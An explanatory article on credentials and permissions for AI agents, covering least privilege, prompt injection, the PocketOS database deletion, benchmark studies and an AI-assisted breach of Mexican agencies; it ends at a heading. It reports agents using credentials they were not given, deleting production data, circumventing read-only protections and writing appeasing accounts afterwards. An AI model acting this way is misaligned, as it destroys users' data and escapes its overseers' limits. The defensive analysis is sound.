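# Credential boundaries for AI agents

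## Credentials, permissions and AI agents: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other software, such as reading files, querying databases, sending mail or running commands. Almost all of these actions require the agent to log in with a credential. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, for example a password, key or token. The credentials an agent holds therefore limit the damage it can do. An agent without access to the payroll database cannot delete it, however badly it misreads its instructions, unless it finds someone else's password or a flaw in the database.

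Most of the ideas for setting that limit well are decades older than AI agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes many of the agents' credential problems as the same ones identity management has always had. Agents also add a new difficulty, because nobody knows in advance exactly what steps they will take.

### The agent loop

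OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes how Codex, the company's programming agent, works. A program outside the model puts the user's request into a prompt (the text the model receives) and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a directory. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model requests no more calls. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

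Suppose a manager asks an agent to read one shared folder, draft a report from its contents and mail the report to one person, Alice. The task is simplified from one used throughout *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026). On its first pass through the loop, the agent lists the folder. On the next few it opens the files, and on the last it sends the mail. The model only produces text, so a file opens only when the surrounding program passes the model's request to the file store. The agent needs a credential for that step and another for the mail service, but none for drafting the report. Software outside the model checks both credentials. It does not read the prompt, so no wording in the prompt can change how it checks them.

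Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a service, such as a mailbox, and gives the agent a list of operations. MCP relies on existing standards for logins, chiefly OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions. An agent may see "send mail" on the list and still be refused when it tries, because listing an operation does not grant permission to use it.

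### Four questions at every login

A system that receives a request from the agent has four things to establish, and it can get one right while getting another wrong.

An access system needs to know who is making a request. When an agent reads a folder on a manager's behalf, the file store's log might record the reader as "report-agent" or under the manager's own name, and only the first entry shows that software read it. For this reason, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, calls for access systems that can tell agents from people.

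A name is only a claim, however, and needs proof. Establishing who or what is making a request is called authentication. On the shared computers of the 1970s, the user typed a name and then a password "presumably known only to that person", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. The report agent would more likely send a token, which the file store checks.

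The next step is authorization, which means deciding what the requester may do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate it with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. Both have proved who they are, but the system grants them different permissions. Similarly, the file store may let the report agent read the folder but not change anything in it.

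The last question is on whose behalf the agent acts. Delegation gives the agent part of the manager's authority while keeping both identifiable, so the mail service can record that the agent sent the report for her. If she gives the agent her password instead, the record shows that she sent the report herself. NIST reports that sharing passwords has quickly become a common way to give agents access, and objects that it leaves nobody clearly accountable for what the agent then does.

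### What the common credentials permit

Credentials differ in how long they last, how much access they give and what a thief can do with a copy. The table lists what is typical for six kinds, though some services differ.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | Breadth | Who can use a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | Everything the account may do | Anyone, unless the service also demands a second proof, such as a code from a phone |
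| API key: a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request | Often no expiry date | Often everything the service offers that account | Anyone |
| Access token: a credential issued for limited use | Often minutes or hours, sometimes far longer | The permissions it carries, called its scope | Anyone until it expires, unless the issuer has bound it to one client program |
| Session cookie: text a website stores in the browser after login | Until logout or expiry, from minutes to weeks | Usually everything the user may do on that site | Usually anyone, with no need for the password |
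| SSH key: a secret file for logging in to a remote computer | Usually no expiry date | Usually everything the remote account may do, including running commands | Anyone, unless a passphrase protects the file |
| Cloud role: a set of permissions that a program on rented computers can take on | The role stays; the temporary credentials it yields usually last hours at most | Whatever the administrator attached to the role | Usually anyone holding the temporary credentials, until they expire |

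The last column matters because most of the credentials in the table behave like bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, calls the alternative a client-bound token, which is cryptographically tied to one program. A thief who copies the token can't use it without that program's secret key. According to NIST, keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, where they are easy to copy.

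The more a credential gives access to, the more damage someone with a copy can do. Saltzer and Schroeder compare information under uniform protection to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them. An API key often gives this kind of access. NIST says that API keys give "broad, unscoped access", which is slightly overstated because some services sell or issue restricted keys. Limiting a credential's lifetime also limits the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a password might have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, so that a stolen one would soon be useless.

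With the manager's mail password, the report agent could read her whole mailbox, delete it and write to anyone in her name. With an access token scoped to sending mail, it could only write to anyone in her name. That is still more than the task requires, because the manager wanted the report to go only to Alice. Zhou and Zhang use this case to show how a restriction can be lost between the user's decision and the credential. The user approves sending one summary to one recipient, and the system records this correctly but then issues a token for sending mail in general. The mail service can check that token correctly and still send the report to Bob, because the token doesn't limit who can receive it.

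### Least privilege

The general mail token violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. That reason applies well to agents, which can do harm by mistake, without any malice. They add that if few programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to investigate when someone has misused it.

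Under fail-safe defaults, another principle in the same list, permissions should name what a program may do and deny everything else. Suppose the manager's administrator forgets an entry. If the list names what the agent may open, the agent is refused access, someone complains and the administrator fixes the mistake the same day. If the list names what the agent may not open, the forgotten folder stays open and probably nobody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

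### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ordinary computers make least privilege awkward. On Windows or Unix, a program asks for a file by name, and the operating system decides mostly by whose account the program is running under. The program then has ambient authority, which is permission it can use simply because of where it runs or whose account it runs under. If the manager starts the report agent on her laptop under her own account, it can open her tax returns as easily as the shared folder, although she never gave it the tax returns and may not have thought of them. NIST says agents are commonly deployed this way because it is convenient.

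Ambient authority also allows a subtler failure, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them for someone who lacks them. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a name that comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

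The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

It is surprisingly hard to say who made the mistake. Hardy considers having the compiler reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any file in SYSX, but some users might have a right to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in SYSX, and could not specify which one it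 was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name, and the compiler has a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user with no ticket for the billing records cannot pass one to the compiler, so the attack cannot start. Hardy was an architect at a company that had built an operating system on this principle. He claims that ordinary access lists cannot solve the problem, but leaves the proof as an exercise for the reader. His diagnosis doesn't depend on the remedy, though, and it applies to AI agents almost unchanged.

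### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In Zhou and Zhang's version, one of the documents the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy the report to Bob. The document's writer has no right to send mail for the manager, but the agent does, so if it complies it is a confused deputy. The agent is in a worse position than the compiler, which received the user's file name in a slot meant for file names. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it might take any sentence in the folder for a request.

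The agent also can't ignore everything in the documents, because its job is to use them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. A company directory that supplies Alice's address helps the agent make a choice the manager has already permitted. The line about Bob would widen the permission, which a document has no authority to do. A credential that works only for mail to Alice enforces that limit even when the model misses the distinction, but it doesn't stop planted text from corrupting the report she receives.

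### Why an agent's permissions are hard to know beforehand

With a conventional program, an administrator can study the code, or watch it run for a while, and list the permissions it uses. An agent chooses its steps while running, in response to what it finds. The shared folder may contain a link to a spreadsheet stored elsewhere, or a scanned page that the agent cannot read without sending it to an outside service. The manager could not see either of these when setting the task. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

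Zhou and Zhang argue that the phrase "the permissions a task needs" is misleading, because different plans for the same task need different permissions. One plan for the report processes the files locally, while another fetches a larger set of records and uploads them to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so a tool that trims unused permissions would not remove any of them, even though the first plan does the job with less exposure. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat the choice of plan as part of the problem. Let G be the permissions the user has granted and A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one where A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the user has already granted everything the plan requires. If G contains only reading the folder and mailing Alice, the local plan meets this condition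 and the upload plan does not. If no adequate plan meets it, the agent can request a specific additional permission, offer a lesser result or ask the user a question.

Employees also choose their steps as they go, and giving them broad access has mostly worked for companies. But according to NIST, agents operate at a speed and scale far beyond a person's, and may try several routes to a goal, including ones their owners never thought of. The manager may still be tempted to treat the agent like a trusted employee and give it access to the whole shared drive so that it doesn't stall at the linked spreadsheet. The report will probably arrive on time, but the agent will also be able to read every other folder on the drive and, if the permission she picked includes editing, overwrite the files in them.

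## How an over-broad credential turns an agent's mistake into an incident

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It could do so because it came across a token whose permissions went far beyond the job PocketOS had created the token for.

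### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes before release, when it hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from its hosting provider, Railway.

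To delete a Railway volume, the agent needed an API token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. The agent used it in a single request that called Railway's "volumeDelete" operation. Railway's API accepted the token and, without requiring confirmation, deleted the volume, which held the live production database with the customers' data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

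The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

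Railway eventually recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News story, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says 30 minutes, but counts from when he and Crane got in touch. By then Crane had been waiting for more than 30 hours.

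The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026" (*AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026)), but 25 April was a Saturday. The database's own entry gives 24 April.

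In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The staging task, the credential mismatch and the purpose of the token are less well supported, because they come from Crane's account.

The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had "violated every principle" it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents sometimes write what will appease the user. The explanation is plausible and may be right, but the agent wrote it after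 the deletion, in reply to an angry customer.

Cursor seems to have given no public reply. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement, and Leib had asked both for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. Such protection can be narrow. According to a reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about a different case in which an agent deleted a user's Documents folder, Cursor's protection for outside files covers only the editor's own file tools, not terminal commands. The PocketOS agent also deleted the volume with a terminal command.

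### Five limits that could have stopped it

Railway would have refused the request if the token had permitted only changes to domains. Crane complains that Railway offered no such token and that "every token is effectively root", meaning unrestricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's was account-scoped, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

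According to Railway's documentation, *Public API*, a customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment in one project. The documentation lists no way to limit which operations a token permits if customers create it for their own scripts, although outside applications can get a selection of permissions through OAuth. So Crane was wrong that nobody could narrow a Railway token, but he was apparently right that he could not have made one limited to domain operations.

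A token limited to the staging environment should not have worked on production. But it might not have suited the original job of managing domains. Those were presumably live, so PocketOS would have needed a production token, which the agent could have found in the same file. Going by the agent's explanation, staging and production may also have shared a volume. In that case, a staging token would protect the live data only if Railway checks every environment that a deletion would affect.

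The agent could not have found the token if it had not been stored on disk. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server for this reason. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and the agent uses short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. This prevents the agent from finding a token it was never meant to have, but the credentials it is meant to have can still be too broad.

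Delayed deletion would have made the result reversible without changing the agent's error or the token. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their accounts, already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted them at once. The company extended the delay to the API within days, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). The delay was still in force in August, when Railway's support bot told a customer who wanted a volume gone that nobody could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026)). The delay works only for deletions, and only if someone notices within two days. It would not help if the report agent mailed the manager's files to a stranger.

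Separate backups eventually saved PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" offsite whether or not a customer sets up its own. But the API call had deleted PocketOS's own backups along with the volume, or at least made them look unavailable in the dashboard, so PocketOS spent a weekend running on three-month-old data while a much better copy existed. Railway has since put the same delay on deleting backups.

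Any of the five safeguards might have spared the company that weekend. Crane asks for a sixth, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

### How often agents use credentials they were not given

The PocketOS incident became famous because it went so badly, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Developers have seen milder versions. The American Bazaar, a news site, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, took a GitHub access token that was not its own and, in another case, used a Slack token it found in its environment to reach systems that were off limits. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report published with the model, that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. In one case it copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job that the user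 had only asked it to keep alive.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites that case and notes that the large developers find such behaviour by monitoring their own internal traffic, which outsiders cannot see. Lim and Neo instead built a test from public material. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model continue each one, writing both the user's messages and the computer's responses. The second model steered the agent into a situation much like the one at PocketOS. The user asks the agent to upload its code and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes into a project). The service rejects the agent's own credential, and a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague.

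Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each went through all 100 sessions and used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of them, DeepSeek most often. In one run, DeepSeek wrote that switching accounts might be risky, then switched anyway. When the simulated user objected that the pull request appeared under the colleague's name, the agent logged in as her again to close it.

These rates are rough. Six uses in 100 sessions are compatible with an underlying rate of about 3% to 12%, so the ranking of the models could be chance. The rates probably also understate how often an agent uses a colleague's credential once it finds it, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. The scoring looks sound on a small sample, since a person who reread ten of the sessions agreed with the automated judge on all of them.

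Agents can also mishandle credentials that a task does require. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), a paper on generating test scenarios, all four pairings of agent and model leaked production credentials during a harmless data migration. The agents could have referred to the credentials by name instead of exposing their values. This result comes from a single task, used as the paper's opening illustration.

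*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader category, which covers any action on a harmless task that changes something, or reads something sensitive, beyond what the user permitted. In one scenario, the user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the folder contains the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products deleted that file. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the software around a model strongly affects the rate. Some of these violations are doubtful, because people who reviewed a sample of 50 runs confirmed only about three quarters of those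 flagged by the scoring rules.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

A company can estimate what such errors will cost it with a simple multiplication:

expected harm = N × p × h

Here N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that a task ends in a harmful error, and h is the harm the credential permits per error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives its coding agent 10,000 tasks a year. In one task out of 100, a service rejects the agent's credential and the agent can access another one. In 5% of those cases, the agent takes the other credential and does something destructive with it. The probability of such an error in any one task is p = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, so the company should expect five a year. The damage from each error depends on what the credential allows the agent to do.

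| Illustrative case | Chance of error per task (p) | Harm per error (h) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token | 1 in 2,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Account-wide token, agent ten times more reliable | 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Staging-only token, original agent | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

The more reliable agent is a great improvement, but its expected harm is still 40 times that of the original agent with a staging-only token. The improvement also may not last, since the agent would be back to five errors a year if the company responded by giving it ten times as much work.

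A low error rate is also easy to misjudge from experience. A developer who has watched an agent complete 100 tasks without an error has learned very little about how it will perform over the next year. If errors are independent and each task has probability p of an error, the chance of at least one error in N tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At one error in 2,000 tasks, the chance is 5% over the first 100 tasks, 39% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 10,000.

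Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one agent that meet the same misconfigured service will tend to make the same mistake. This bunches the errors together without changing the average. The average is also a poor guide for a small company, because a single $200,000 loss might put it out of business. Since h varies from one error to the next, using its worst-case value gives an upper bound rather than a forecast.

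An agent with narrow credentials will sometimes stall because it lacks a permission. If that happened in one task out of 50 and each stall took $20 of somebody's time, the staging-only case would cost another $4,000 a year. That is clearly worth paying in this example, but it might not be for an agent that can do little harm anyway.

### Mistakes and prompt injections

An attacker can cause the same harm as a mistake. The manager's report agent might mail the report to Bob because it misreads the company directory, or because someone planted an instruction in the shared folder. A token that works only for mail to Alice prevents both. None of the accounts of the PocketOS deletion mentions planted text, but anyone who had managed to plant some could have directed the agent to use the same token.

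An injection differs from a mistake in both p and h. A mistake often hits something unimportant, but an attacker picks the target, so h moves towards the worst harm the credential permits. An attacker can also keep trying, which raises p. VentureBeat reports injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 85% by the tenth, so attempts must have failed repeatedly on some test cases. The single-attempt rate still greatly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success.

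An agent's own mistakes and planted instructions call for partly different defences. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped PocketOS if, as it seems, there was no hostile text to find. Training an agent to ask before it acts could lower p in both cases. A narrower credential lowers h in both, even if no one can tell afterwards which one occurred.

### Was the model at fault, or the permissions?

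Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called an old part of Railway's API with a fully permissioned token. Some criticism of the model is fair. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and most employees would have checked before wiping a disk to fix a login problem. Crane adds that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules both prohibited this sort of action. However, the rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting a volume violated the rule's intent more than its wording.

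Better instructions might well have helped. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each attempted 128 tasks. Given the original requests, the agents made changes the user had not authorized in 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks, respectively. When the researchers added a statement of what was in scope, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. They also completed more of the work correctly, with Codex rising from 34% to 99%. Explaining the environment without saying what is permitted seems to help much less. In a separate experiment that the paper cites, Wang and colleagues clarified only the environment's terms, and agents still changed the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything.

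Qu and colleagues found the same effect in reverse when they removed the statement of scope from 76 scenarios. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% without it. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in their larger, more varied set, so how much a scope statement helps probably depends on the task.

Instructions still leave the decision to the model. Lim and Neo also had agents try to edit a read-only file, and in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions the agents got around the protection, often by changing the file's permissions themselves. They could do that because they ran with the user's ambient authority. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against getting around the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. Even zero violations in a test of 128 tasks is compatible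 with a true rate of about 2%, which would mean some 200 violations over 10,000 tasks.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, blames the permissions. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), he argues that the agent "guessed wrong with root access" and that the real question is why anyone gave it production credentials. Strictly speaking, nobody did, since the agent found the token by searching. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway, Crane and Varadarajan all have an interest in who is blamed, because Railway provided the token, Crane created it and PocketOS stored it, and Varadarajan sells security products.

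The deletion needed both failures. If the agent had asked, the token would have stayed unused in its file. Railway would also have rejected the deletion with an error if the token had covered only domains. But it makes more sense to fix the permissions first, because PocketOS could have replaced the token in an afternoon and tested that the new one could not touch production, whereas no amount of testing can show that a model's error rate is zero.

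Permissions can't prevent every mistaken deletion, though. An agent that clears out old volumes must be able to delete volumes, and Railway's tokens don't distinguish an abandoned volume from one the business depends on if both are in the same environment. The company then relies on the agent's judgement, and on a delay or a person's approval before the deletion becomes final.

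## How credentials found along the way spread an intrusion

The agent at PocketOS found one token and used it once. An intruder can often go further, because a system that accepts a found password may contain other passwords, and each may open another system. How far the intruder gets depends as much on where people have stored and reused credentials as on which credential the intruder had first.

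### Reach as a graph

The reach of a set of credentials is every system that someone holding them can enter, including by using other credentials found along the way. An administrator can draw it as a graph, with arrows from each credential to every system that accepts it and from each system to every credential that someone inside could read. Every system on a path of arrows from the starting credentials is within reach.

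The calculation goes in rounds. Let C₀ be the credentials at the start, opens(c) the systems that accept credential c, and holds(s) the credentials someone can read inside system s. In round k:

Sₖ = every system in opens(c), for any c in Cₖ₋₁

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ plus every credential in holds(s), for any s in Sₖ

The calculation tests every available credential on every system, then collects the credentials stored in the systems that opened. It repeats until a round finds no new credentials, and the systems opened by then are the reach. It always stops because a company has a finite number of credentials. The order of the attempts doesn't affect the final set, and neither do loops, such as two servers that store each other's passwords.

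People often use one password for several systems, which adds an arrow from that password to each system. They also often store passwords in plaintext (readable text), which adds an arrow from the system storing the password to the password itself. Neither habit does much harm alone. An intruder can't use a shared password that nobody can find, and a plaintext password for an unimportant server gives access only to that server.

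### Five systems and one shared password

Suppose the manager's company has a file store, a test server, a backup server, a payroll database and a mail service. The report agent has a token for reading one shared folder in the file store, and a thief copies it. The setup is invented, but each part of it is ordinary:

- The shared folder contains an old setup note with the administrator's password for the test server.
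- The administrator used the same password for the backup server.
- The test server stores a key to the file store, from which it copies sample documents.
- The backup server stores a login for the payroll database, which it copies every night.
- The payroll database stores a password for the mail service, which it uses to send payslips.

| Round | Credential used | System newly opened | Credential found there |
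|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folder token | File store | Administrator's password |
| 2 | Administrator's password | Test server | Key to the file store |
| 2 | Administrator's password | Backup server | Payroll login |
| 3 | Payroll login | Payroll database | Mail password |
| 4 | Mail password | Mail service | None |

The thief started with permission to read one folder and got into all five systems. Nobody had given the report agent access to payroll, and an administrator who checked its token would have found nothing wrong.

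Now the administrator gives the backup server its own password and changes nothing else. In the first round, the thief enters the file store and finds the note. In the second round, the password in the note opens the test server but not the backup server. The test server holds only the key to the file store, which the thief has already entered, so the thief gains nothing in the third round. The thief now reaches two systems instead of five, although the payroll login and the mail password are still where they were.

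A thief might start from a different system. The next table gives the number of systems the thief could reach from each starting point, including the starting point itself.

| Starting point | Reach with the shared password | Reach with separate passwords |
|---|---|---|
| File store | 5 | 2 |
| Test server | 5 | 2 |
| Backup server | 3 | 3 |
| Payroll database | 2 | 2 |
| Mail service | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.0 |

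Separate passwords don't protect the payroll database from someone who starts in the backup server, because that server still holds the payroll login. The administrator could instead remove that login and leave the shared password alone. The average would again be 2.0, and no other system would give access to the payroll database. But a thief in the file store could still enter the backup server and read last night's copy of the payroll, so this is the worse choice if the goal is to protect the data. Deleting the setup note lowers the average to 1.8, but it could rise again if someone writes another note.

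The report agent could follow the same path, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, so what it can reach also affects h, the harm per error in the expected-harm formula. For the folder token, h looks like the harm from exposing one folder, but in the worst case it is the harm from losing everything the agent can reach, which here includes payroll and the company's mail.

### Limits of the calculation

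The number of systems reached is a crude measure of how far an intrusion has spread, because one login may permit more than another on the same system. The folder token reads a single folder, while the test server's key might read the whole file store. In the example, finding that key did not open a new system, but it could have exposed many more files. A more detailed graph has a separate point for each level of access, such as "file store, one folder" and "file store, everything".

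If the backup server required a code from the administrator's phone as well as a password, the shared password alone would not get the intruder in. The calculation accounts for this by treating a system as open only when the intruder holds everything the system requires.

Default passwords, which manufacturers set and often publish, belong in C₀ because an intruder has them before starting. So do passwords that are easy to guess. A software flaw is an arrow that requires no credential, so a graph made only of credentials omits some routes.

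The bigger practical problem is that people can't draw arrows they don't know about, and setup notes like the one in the example are easily forgotten. A company that computes its reach from a list of known secrets will therefore tend to underestimate it.

In another respect the answer is too large, because it assumes that the intruder finds every credential and that nobody interferes. Suppose the company notices a break-in after 24 hours and shuts everything down. An intruder who needs a day for each round gets no further than the file store, while one who needs an hour finishes all four rounds in four hours. Both face the same graph, so anything that speeds up the search makes old, neglected credentials more dangerous.

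### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used commercial AI to help break into nine Mexican government organizations. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) describes a single operator working across federal, state and municipal bodies. The main account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company that recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and published a technical report on it in April 2026.

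The intruder used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and ran the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured text in Spanish.

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, 5,317 commands and 305 servers. That is about five commands per prompt, so the operator was not typing each command. But the prompts averaged more than 20 a day over roughly seven weeks, which suggests that a person kept steering throughout. The 305 servers show how large the operation was, but not how far found credentials spread the intrusion, because the count doesn't separate servers the intruder entered with a found credential from those entered in some other way.

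According to Dragos, the intruder's central tool after breaking in was a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude. Its 49 modules included ones for harvesting credentials, accessing databases and automating movement between machines. The program collected credentials from systems that were already open and helped the intruder enter others. Claude kept revising it during the intrusion as parts failed.

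It is less clear how much of the spread was due to credentials. Dragos lists credential abuse among the familiar weaknesses behind the AI-assisted intrusions it has observed, and warns in particular about weak authentication and default passwords, but it doesn't say how much each weakness contributed to the Mexican campaign. The totals for prompts and commands don't show whether access came from a harvested password that opened one server, a shared password that opened twenty, or a software flaw that required no password, and each of these would need a different fix.

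An attacker directed the agents in this breach, and the agencies had issued them no credentials, so giving AI agents narrower tokens would not have prevented it. The breach is evidence of the risk from credentials that organizations leave where intruders can find them. An intruder working by hand could have found the same credentials, but more slowly.

The models contributed more than speed. Dragos found that Claude recognized the importance of one target without any hint from the operator, but Claude was still following the operator's instruction to survey the network for valuable information. Whether an AI company should have prevented that is a question about misuse of its models, and it has little bearing on how to set permissions for an agent that a company has chosen to use.

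### Why the figures differ, and who disputes them

Accounts of the breach differ partly because some follow Gambit's first blog post and others follow its later technical report, which Live Science dates to 24 February and 10 April respectively. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team dated 4 March, repeats the early figures of at least 10 agencies, including one financial institution, and more than 150 gigabytes of data. The April figure is nine agencies, perhaps only because it leaves out the financial institution.

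The later accounts also count records instead of gigabytes. Live Science quotes Gambit's totals as 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. These totals are compatible with 150 gigabytes, which would allow about 770 bytes for each of the 195 million records, enough for a name, an address, a tax number and a few other details. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million cannot all be different living residents. They presumably include companies, dead people or duplicates.

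Accounts also differ on who carried out the breach and how long it lasted. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* and SOCRadar attribute it to a lone hacker, whereas Live Science describes a small group. Live Science also reports that it lasted two and a half months, which is too long if the intruder started in late December and finished in mid-February.

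The state government of Jalisco, Mexico, denied that anyone had breached its systems and said that only federal networks were affected. Mexico's National Electoral Institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months. Anthropic said it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also banned the intruder's accounts and said its models had refused requests that violated its policies. The models could still have carried out other requests, so this doesn't rule out the GPT use that Dragos describes.

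The denials are difficult to assess from outside. Gambit worked from the campaign's own material, which is good evidence of what the intruder tried but can make a failed attempt look like a success. An agency that relies on its own logs can miss an intrusion they didn't record. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly scripts, and confirmed a serious compromise at one victim, a water utility. For the other victims, the public evidence still comes mainly from Gambit.

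### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

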